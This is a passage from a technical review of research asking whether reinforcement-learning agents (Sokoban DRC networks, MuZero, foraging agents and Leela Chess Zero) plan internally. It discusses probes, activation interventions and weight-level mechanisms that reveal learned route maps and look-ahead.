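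A table of stored actions can't gain from thinking steps, because waiting doesn't change the table. A network that merely applies stored rules could still gain from them. Each update passes information only to neighbouring squares, apart from a pooled summary of the whole board, so the relevant information may need several updates to reach the right place. This plausibly explains why DRC(1,1), which makes one update per move, gains from thinking steps. It's a less plausible explanation for DRC(3,3), whose nine updates per move are enough to carry information across the 8 by 8 playing area, at least in a straight line.

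Two controls would help. One is to show the agent a different level during the thinking steps and swap in the real one at the first move. If the gain remains, the agent was not using the extra time to work on that particular board. The other is to compare boards of equal size on which the trap is either two or ten pushes away. The gain should be larger where the trap is further away if it comes from look-ahead, but about the same on both if it comes from slow transmission. The link with solution length is only weak evidence of look-ahead, since long levels are harder for almost any method. Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the thinking a level needed matched the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm, and found little relation, so what the network does with the time doesn't resemble A\*.

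The same agent also takes extra time without being forced to. It has no "wait" action, but it sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box, paying the step penalty all the way round. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent was pacing to gain computation before an irreversible push, and tested this in three ways:

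- They forced six thinking steps at the start, and about 75% of the early loops disappeared.
- They waited until the agent was about to walk a loop of a given length and held it still for that many steps instead. In at least 60% of levels it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, and 30 steps is the median length of a whole solution on ordinary levels.
- They retrained the network with a "wait" action that cost less than moving. The cheaper waiting was, the more the agent waited in place of walking, while the total number of steps spent in loops and waits stayed roughly constant.

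The substitution result is strong evidence that most loops are not caused by dithering, where the agent wavers between two moves with nearly equal stored values, because standing still worked as well as walking. The retraining result is somewhat less clear, since the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%.

None of this shows that the decision to pause is itself planned. Training may have reinforced loops on the kinds of board where loops had tended to increase reward, much as it reinforced the letters in Hanna and Corrado's grid. The pause would then be a habit, and only what the network computes during it might be planning.

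Some of the agent's failures don't look like planning. On one level it tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target, a mistake that any check on consequences should catch. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on larger boards, and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved these up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. A search with enough time would keep following the corridor. The new output stage may have contributed to this failure, so it is weaker evidence than the two-box failure on the ordinary board.

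### Switching a planner off

Researchers don't know in advance whether the DRC contains a planner, but MuZero has one built in, a tree search guided by a learned policy and value function. They can therefore switch the search off and see what is lost. The search chooses actions during training, supplies the improved choices that the policy learns to copy, and chooses actions after training.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested the three jobs of planning separately on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go, Atari games and simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100.

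| Jobs given to the deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step look-ahead for learning only) | 46.7 |
| Supplying choices for the policy to copy | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

An agent that planned during training but not afterwards kept about 90% of its performance. Search at decision time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. During training, searching just two steps ahead gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

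Good play on a puzzle that seems to demand planning is therefore poor evidence that the player searches explicitly when it moves, because cached behaviour learned from a planner can look almost the same. The remaining policy network might also do some looking ahead itself, which this experiment can't detect. Explicit search still helps on harder levels. Guez and colleagues report that a larger DRC solved 80% of their hardest Sokoban levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by DRC(1,1) solved 94% in ten hours.

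Hamrick and colleagues' results also weaken two of the behavioural criteria for planning, good generalisation and improvement with extra thinking time. In new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man, search helped MuZero a little, and it helped more when the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. But agents trained on few mazes still levelled off far below what direct training on the test mazes would have given. Search relied on the learned policy and values, which did not generalise to the new mazes. Very large searches also lowered MuZero's scores on several tasks as errors in its predictions built up. The DRC's slight decline beyond 16 thinking steps therefore doesn't count against planning, and its ability to handle seven boxes is weaker support for planning than it first appears.

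### Foraging from memory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a setting called ForageWorld, where the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window around itself on a 96 by 96 grid, rather than the whole board as in Sokoban. The agent eats cows, which live in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. Lakes supply water, predators chase the agent, and sleep restores its energy but leaves it immobile. At each step it receives a reward of 0.5 if health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below. Each episode takes place in a new arena.

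The agents were standard recurrent networks with 512 units, trained with model-free reinforcement learning. Some also had to predict their own position relative to the starting point, which improved performance in large arenas. A trained agent placed in an unfamiliar arena with its weights frozen first made widening loops out from the start and back. Later it walked fairly directly between food patches it had already found. Networks without memory did much worse.

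Simmons-Edler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices among known patches, taken 50 steps before each meal. The agents favoured patches where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators, and closeness to water made no difference. Three members of the team, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), later reported that the agents also preferred patches they had visited recently and patches with a high past yield. The preference for high past yield is hard to reconcile with the preference for patches where they had eaten less often, unless the two variables measure different things.

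The paper calls all this "planning-like" behaviour, and the hedge is appropriate because a stored rule could produce it: when hungry, head for the remembered patch with the best mix of recency, safety and likely food. Such a rule compares patches by their history and never predicts what will happen after the meal. One test would be to offer two patches with matching histories at equal distances, only one of which is close to a third patch. An agent following the rule would have no preference, while an agent that considers its next trip should choose the patch with a neighbour. The indifference to water slightly favours the rule, though lakes may be common enough that being close to one hardly matters.

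In their 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from moment-to-moment decisions based on memory, or from a simple heuristic. Their stronger evidence is that a linear decoder could use the network's hidden state to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead. But the agents spent about a quarter of their time asleep and motionless, and otherwise often walked straight to places they had visited before. They ate about once every 95 steps, so the predictions extend roughly one meal ahead. The decoder was also trained on the first three quarters of an episode and tested on the last quarter, in the same arena, where an agent repeating its usual routes is easy to predict. The article compares the decoder with a baseline that used only average displacement. A fairer baseline would use the agent's present position, heading and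 recent route, and the decoder's accuracy would suggest a plan only if it exceeded that baseline's.

### Learning when to deliberate

Several papers from 2026 build extra computation into the agent and measure the benefit. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) treat a policy as a program with a limit on its running time. They prove that on some tasks, every policy with a tight limit does arbitrarily worse than one with a looser limit. They also prove that a time-limited policy can match the best one on all its training tasks and still fail on infinitely many longer ones. Neither proof assumes pretraining, so thinking can have value outside the conditions Hanna and Corrado studied with their thought MDPs. The theorems establish that such tasks exist but don't show whether they include any familiar puzzle.

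The experiments cover 31 tasks and use a small network that applies one block repeatedly before acting. More repetitions usually improved performance, though on the discrete puzzles it often peaked at five repetitions. In all five tests on unseen and often longer tasks, the repeating network learned faster than ordinary feedforward networks, including ones with up to five times as many parameters. It also performed better than them by the end of four of the tests.

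Whether the extra computation amounts to planning depends on the task. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the player has to reach a target pattern. The order of presses doesn't matter and pressing a switch twice undoes it, so a network could work out which switches to press without imagining a sequence of moves. In another task, agents learn to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a board and then have to carry them to the opposite corner. They could do this by making two learned trips in a row, without planning the whole route. Ghugare and colleagues could rule this out by adding layouts in which the first familiar trip leads to a dead end.

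An agent might also learn how much computation to use for each decision. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) let a policy refine its internal representation up to eight times and trained it to choose when to stop, using reward minus a penalty for computation. It used 3.3 refinements on average across 12 tasks. Compared with the best policy with a fixed number of refinements, it scored higher on seven tasks (clearly on three), tied on one and did worse on four. One of those four was a simple navigation task through four rooms, where always using all eight refinements worked better.

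The learned stopping rule did far worse on most tasks than a reference policy that received difficulty estimates from the simulator. It never closed more than 18% of the gap between that reference and a fixed policy with the same cap. On the task where it came closest, most of the improvement came from an auxiliary training signal, not from stopping at the right time. A rule that takes more steps in states that look hard can be a cached response to their appearance, so the extra steps are evidence of planning only if they can be shown to compare possible futures.

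*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) gives the agent a real planner. At each decision, a learned controller either takes one action from a fast reactive policy or asks the planner for a sequence of $k$ actions, which adds $\alpha k$ units of time to the $k$ steps needed to carry them out. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a five-step plan takes 7.5 units of time, so it helps only if the reactive policy would take longer to get equally far. The controller sees the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices, but not the environment directly. Agents with this controller reached goals sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted.

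In a further experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive policy to imitate the planner. As the policy improved, the controller called the planner less often and eventually used only the reactive policy. This change is easy to see here only because the planner is a separate program, so researchers can count the calls to it. If a single network made the same transition, its moves could look the same before and after.

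## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the activations of a DRC(3,3), the recurrent Sokoban network, then altered those plans to see whether its behaviour changed too. They had trained their own copy with model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. A second team later traced much of the same planning process to particular weights in another DRC(3,3). Together, the two studies give the fullest account so far of plans in a network that learned from reward alone.

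### Arrows on squares

A search for plans has to start with a guess about their form. A move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares, and the DRC's memory has one location for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two labels for every square:

- agent approach direction, which gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
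- box push direction, which gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label can be up, down, left, right or "never", where "never" means not during the rest of the episode. If the agent will push a box three squares to the right, onto a target, the box's starting square and the next two have the push direction "right", and the target has "never". The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

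They then trained linear probes on the network's memory. The smallest, a 1x1 probe, sees the 32 numbers at one location and predicts the label of the matching square, using only 160 weights. The baseline is a probe of the same kind that sees what is on the square itself, such as a wall or a box. Since most squares have the label "never", a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by F1, which combines how often a predicted label is correct with how many of the true cases the probe finds, and averaged it over the five labels. These are the averages for the best of the three layers:

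| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One memory location | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3x3 patch of memory | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A 3x3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the board is almost useless for predicting where the agent will go. Widening the view to a 3x3 patch of the board doubles the baseline's score, while a 3x3 view of the network's memory adds very little, so the memory at each location already contains what the network needs from the surrounding squares. A linear probe on nine squares of the board still can't follow a route around a wall. Beating it shows that the network has computed something about the route, which it might do with or without a search.

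Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a timed list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many weights as the 1x1 probes. The plan therefore looks more like a map with arrows than a list. The arrows for one box form a sequence, but the map doesn't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes. That order matters because pushing the wrong box first can make a level unsolvable.

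### How the map fills in

The researchers next held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. They read the map after each pass, and its F1 score rose with more passes in all three layers. The score measures how well the map matches what the agent later did, not how well it matches a correct solution, so it would also rise if the network slowly settled on a bad plan.

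A set of hand-made corridor levels provides better evidence. The agent starts beside a box, and the box is beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor without any thinking steps. It needed one, two and three thinking steps, respectively, to solve half of the levels at the three longer lengths.

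This is close to the control that distinguishes look-ahead from slow transmission. All the boards are 8 by 8, so a 14-square corridor has to bend to fit, and a signal that spread straight across the board could cover the distance within a single move. The time the agent needs seems to depend instead on the length of the route, as it should if the network works its way along the corridor. The decoded maps agree with this, because arrows grow backwards from the far box until they reach the mouth of the corridor, and only then does the arrow on the near box change so that the agent pushes it aside.

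Bush and colleagues conclude from maps like these that the network runs something similar to a parallel bidirectional search. A bidirectional search extends routes forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until they meet. This greatly reduces the work for an ordinary search program, since four options per step give about a million sequences of ten steps, but only 1,024 sequences of five steps from each end. The network appears to extend routes from several boxes and several targets at once, which it can do because each pass updates every square.

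The evidence for this is mainly pictures. Bush and colleagues show five examples each of forward, backward and parallel extension, all on levels they designed to make plans easy to see. They call the analysis qualitative, and it does not show how often the network works this way.

The same applies to their examples of revised plans, which matter most for the condition that an agent must evaluate its plans. On one level, the arrows on the map first lead a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. After a few more passes, they show a longer route. On another level, the arrows for two boxes first lead to the same target, although one box can only go there and the other could go elsewhere. The arrows later lead the second box to a different target. The DRC that paces in loops doesn't always make this correction.

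Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play, which never happened in training. After the first step, they added a wall across a route that the network had already mapped. In all five examples, the arrows changed to show another route. They also tried removing a wall to open a shorter route. The arrows switched to it in three examples and stayed on the longer route in two. A network that planned afresh from the current board would have switched every time, so the two failures suggest that the network stores a plan and repairs it when something blocks the route. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

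### Changing the map

The maps could still be a by-product that has no influence on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take either route to the area with the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes to a target by either route. They drew 25 levels of each type and used rotation and reflection to make eight versions of each, for 200 levels per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

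At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at the squares along the short route. They also added one arrow at the first square of the long route until the agent had followed it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

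| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, but their results varied widely. In layer 3 on the Agent-Shortcut levels, the standard deviation across five random vectors was 38 percentage points, so at least one of them must have worked on more than half of the levels. Presumably almost any steady disturbance along the short path can make the agent avoid it. Compared with the random vectors, the Box-Shortcut result is modest in layer 1 and very strong in layer 3.

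When Bush and colleagues added only the arrow and left out the "never" vectors, the interventions succeeded less often, especially in Agent-Shortcut levels. Much of the interventions' success in those levels therefore depends on marking the short path as unused. But the network completed the rest of the long route without the researchers supplying it, and the maps decoded after four steps show the new route in place.

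The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play on 200 further levels with a box at the mouth of a corridor, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. In one version, they added a single arrow for the agent's own path at the mouth of the corridor and left the near box's arrow unchanged. The added arrow made it as if the network had already traced the path back from the far end. This was highly successful in layer 2, where it led the agent to push the near box out of the way. Adding an arrow to the near box in the same layer worked no better than adding random vectors.

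Changing the network's prediction of where the agent would go later changed which push the agent made now, which bears directly on whether the network evaluates plans. But the check may be quite simple. The agent's future path and the badly placed box would occupy the same square, so the network only has to detect that clash and need not score the whole plan.

### The weights that build a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond reading the plan and explains how the weights produce it. The study examines the DRC(3,3) that paces in loops, which had trained for two billion steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both this study and the one by Bush and colleagues, so the teams aren't fully independent. However, they studied separate networks, one of which receives the board as coloured pixels and the other as symbols.

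The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by eye and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of routes. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Twenty path channels cover boxes, ten cover the agent, and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets and other objects, eight hold the next move, and 21 had no clear meaning.

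Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later crossing stays in a long-term channel until the first has happened, then moves to a short-term channel. The channels therefore represent some of the order of the moves, which a plain map of arrows lacks.

One level shows how the network builds a plan. A box has to move down and to the right to reach its target. It can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

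1. The network's input filters raise the numbers beside the box and beside the target. Both routes are already faintly visible during the first step.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments. (A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square.) One type of kernel carries a high number in the "box right" channel one square to the right, forwards from the box. Another carries it one square to the left, backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity from "down" to "right" and so produce turns. Because they are weaker, routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
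3. Negative numbers stop the routes from running past the target or into walls. They come from the input filters and from the channels that mark fixed objects.
4. At the box's square, "down" and "right" now compete. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more, so it wins during the second step. The extension kernels carry the outcome along the route, and the other route fades.
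5. The box's route passes into the agent's channels, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand to push. Other channels pick out the next move. Once the agent has moved, the new picture of the board erases the arrow it has just used.

On a similar level with two equal routes, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active.

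Another level, 20 by 20, has a dead end and shows how the network abandons a route. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction and continues straight, because the kernels that extend a route straight are stronger than those that turn it. The route turns at one wall and runs into another. Strong negative values at the second wall then spread back along the route through the same kernels that built it. They weaken the route back to the junction, and the other branch grows until it meets the route coming forwards from the box.

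Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative activations near the wall positive. The route then remained in place and ran through the wall. They repeated the change on 512 levels, at moments when a square on a route had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had a negative activation. The change preserved the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activations that serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

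The best evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from changing a signal inside it that marked a candidate route as impossible. After the change, the network kept the route.

The network checks whether a route is possible, but apparently doesn't work out how much reward it will lose along the way, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. It seems to keep whichever route connects first or most strongly, which is usually the shorter one because short routes take less time to build. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network's memory with two partly built routes that would be 13 and 7 squares long when complete. When each lacked only its last two squares, the network kept the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it kept the shorter route.

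The DRC meets the second condition if "evaluating consequences" only means predicting them and using the predictions to choose a route. The network predicts that a box can't pass through a wall, and it discards routes because of that. A search like MuZero's also estimates how good each outcome is. If evaluation must include such estimates, the DRC has only part of what planning requires.

Taufeeque and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. They regard the path channels as something like a learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. The internal search is well supported. The evidence that the network has a goal is weaker, because the only objective they identify is that routes should lead boxes to targets,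 and it exists as a pattern of weights for this one game.

### How much of the agent's play this explains

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should do badly when they can't carry information forward. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a set of channels had kept from earlier and let the network recompute those channels from the observation. On medium levels, erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that difference could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%. The agent still solved some levels with every path channel erased, presumably because it can rebuild a short plan during the three passes before each move.

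They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, over 10,000 steps of play:

| What they edited | How often the agent took a different chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box channels and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
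| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores have little to do with planning, because they come from channels just before the output. The box channels are the important case, and their improvement over the probe is within the margins of error. The channels for the agent's own movements do much better than the probe but still fail almost half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that the scores include steps when it was. All these scores concern a single action, so the long detours that Bush and colleagues produced are better evidence that a plan governs moves several steps later.

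The mechanism also explains why this network fails on zigzag corridors larger than 15 by 15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in the path channels shrink as a route gets longer. On a 40 by 40 level, routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update the memory by a constant, the numbers stayed high for longer and the network solved that level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix reports that the network solved the level at 1.2 and shows it going round in a loop with chaotic activations at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably the correct figure. At 1.2, the network also solved zigzags up to 25 by 25.

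The repair follows from the explanation, so its success is good support for it. But the constant multiplied all the weights of this type, not only the ones that extend routes, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The researchers may therefore not have identified everything that keeps a long route from fading. The fading also shows that extra time can't extend this network's planning indefinitely, because how far it can plan also depends on the strength of weights that it learned on small boards.

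Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. They used an automatic method that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves. On the network they had labelled by hand, this method found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 0.74, so its counts are approximate. Each of the five networks had long-term and short-term path channels, 21 to 31 for boxes and 6 to 8 for the agent. All five had extension kernels, and most clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

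Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the agent's route without improving the plan. They describe their account as partial, and the most important gap is how the agent chooses the order in which it handles the boxes.

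### How planning emerges during training

Both teams also studied when planning appears. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, because the labels depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. The accuracy of the maps and the number of extra levels solved rose together. Copies with poor maps gained little from the extra thinking steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the maps were fairly accurate. Most of the improvement in the maps came early in these 50 million steps, although the fully trained agent's maps were better still.

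Two things that improve over the same stretch of training will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Some of the rise in probe scores must also come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular, since an untrained agent wanders and its path is hard to predict from anything. Bush and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring how much the map improved between the first and the fifteenth pass while the agent stood still. The copies whose maps improved most also tended to gain most from thinking steps. A stronger test would repeat the shortcut interventions on each copy, to see whether agents start to follow altered plans at the same stage as they start to benefit from extra time.

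Taufeeque and colleagues followed one component, the winner-takes-all weights. They averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves, $s$, and to the channels for other directions, $c$, and combined the two as

$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

The measure equals 1 when each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It was near −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached 1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The paper describes this as a rapid phase transition. However, the measure reaches 1 as soon as the two averages have the right signs, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The jump therefore marks when the signs changed, and the weights continued to grow long afterwards.

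Guez and colleagues' DRC could already solve most test levels after about the same number of training steps. If the two training runs are comparable, the competition between routes developed while the agent was learning to solve ordinary levels, rather than later as a refinement for hard ones. Nothing in the training directly rewarded the network for keeping a map or comparing routes, but rewarding it for finishing levels was enough to produce both, at least in a network of this design.

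### A network shaped like its puzzle

The DRC's design may have helped it a great deal in learning to plan. Its memory is shaped like the board and updated locally and repeatedly, which is almost all a network needs to extend routes across a grid, so it may have had little left to learn from reward. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the DRC is particularly well suited to learning to plan in such an environment, and they tested some variations.

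They first trained two other DRC networks for 100 million steps each. One had a single layer that ran nine times per move. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels but gained only 0.8% on medium levels from thinking steps. The other had nine layers that ran once per move, so it was closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% and gained 5.3%. Probes found both kinds of arrow in both networks, and interventions changed the agents' routes. In the nine-layer network, changing a box's route worked far better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes read the route slightly more accurately in layer 8. A network may therefore form a plan in a different layer from the one where probes read it best.

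Their ResNet differs more, because it isn't recurrent and passes the board once through 24 blocks of layers. Probes read the boxes' routes increasingly well up to about the tenth block and the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may work out the boxes' routes first and then the agent's path. The map held a complete plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate.

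Interventions on the ResNet worked very well in the first block, where probes read the plan less accurately than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and then refines it. But changing activations so early may have much the same effect as changing the input board, for example by making a path look blocked, so success in the first block is weaker evidence that the interventions altered a plan. The ResNet shows that this kind of map doesn't depend on recurrence, but it doesn't settle the objection about the grid, because the network keeps the board's layout through all 24 blocks.

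Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in randomly generated mazes while ghosts hunt it. They report evidence from probes that it plans there too, but call the results preliminary. Like Sokoban, Mini PacMan is played on a grid where each move affects only nearby squares. Neither team has tested a transformer, or a task without a spatial layout. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

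The method may also be hard to transfer to other agents. It worked because the researchers could guess what a plan in Sokoban would look like and where the network would store it. An agent that writes software or controls a robot arm has no obvious equivalent of an arrow on a square, so failing to find a plan in one could just mean that the researchers had guessed wrong.

An experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of how difficult that guess is. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six language-model agents a trained network, the game, and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. The agents worked without web access in Station, an environment where they choose their own experiments and read one another's results. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts beforehand, and the agents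 recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs. The figure fell to 57.9% without two mechanisms that kept the agents from abandoning a line of research too early. Two other research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, partly because, according to Du and Chung, they made an unsuitable choice of what to probe for at the start.

The Station agents were better at finding representations of future moves than at explaining how the network builds its plans or at changing those plans. They never found the bidirectional search, but this is only slight evidence against it, because Taufeeque and colleagues later found separate forward and backward kernels in the weights.

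The test also gives only partly independent support for the original findings. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and a language model did most of the grading, although a blinded expert largely agreed with it. The score counts matches with the published findings, so it wasn't designed to reveal errors in them. The models may also have seen the original paper during training. But the competing systems used some of the same models and recovered very little. The team also didn't mention bidirectional search, which it probably would have done if it were repeating the paper from memory, since the term appears in the abstract.

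## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search uses both to explore lines of play. Three studies removed the search and examined whether the network itself looks ahead when it picks a move. The network is a transformer without the board-shaped, repeatedly updated memory of the Sokoban networks, so the studies test whether look-ahead also arises in a more general design. But Leela's training included an explicit planner, so any look-ahead the studies found is harder to attribute to reward.

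### A network trained to match a search

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square. It has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that pass information between squares. For any position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from every square, including itself. After the last layer, a policy head gives each legal move a probability, using only the numbers for the move's starting and ending squares. A value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

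The policy plays well without any search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a bot using a slightly smaller Leela network alone reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

Leela's training games come from self-play. Before each move, the engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds possible future positions to a tree one at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that guides it. In each position, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

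$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P_a$ is the probability the policy gives the move, $n_a$ is the number of visits to the move, $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search keeps returning to a move only if it leads to good positions. When the search stops, training pushes the policy's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, its target would be 0.75. The value head learns from the result of the game.

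According to Jenner and colleagues, the network used in all three studies did not play these games but was trained, with supervision, on searches guided by an earlier network. Its policy learned to reproduce, in a single pass, the outcome of a search over many positions. Any look-ahead inside it may therefore be distilled from that planner, whereas the Sokoban networks had only rewards to learn from. However, the training target contains only the visit counts for the present move, not the lines the search examined. If the network represents later moves, it learned to do so because that helped it match the counts.

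### One puzzle, three tests

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The knight move is a blunder if judged by material alone, and its benefit becomes clear only with the rook move.

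They wanted puzzles of this kind, where simple rules of thumb are likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles with solutions of at least three moves, and kept those in which the full network gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50% probability and a far smaller Leela network gave them very little. The small network also had to predict the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The paper's appendix gives the two limits for the small network as 10% and 50%, while the two later studies, which reused the code, give them as 5% and 70%.

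The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a slight change to the board that made Leela stop choosing the solution but hardly affected the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, presumably because a piece there would block the rook's line to the king. The researchers then patched the altered board's activations into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

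In the early layers, h6 mattered most, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will land on the third move, and in the late layers it was g6, where the network reads off the knight move. Across the whole set, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%.

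The information on h4 supports the knight move to g6, because spoiling it by patching made that move less likely. If h4 mattered only because the network was comparing the knight move with the rook move as an alternative, patching should have made the knight move more likely.

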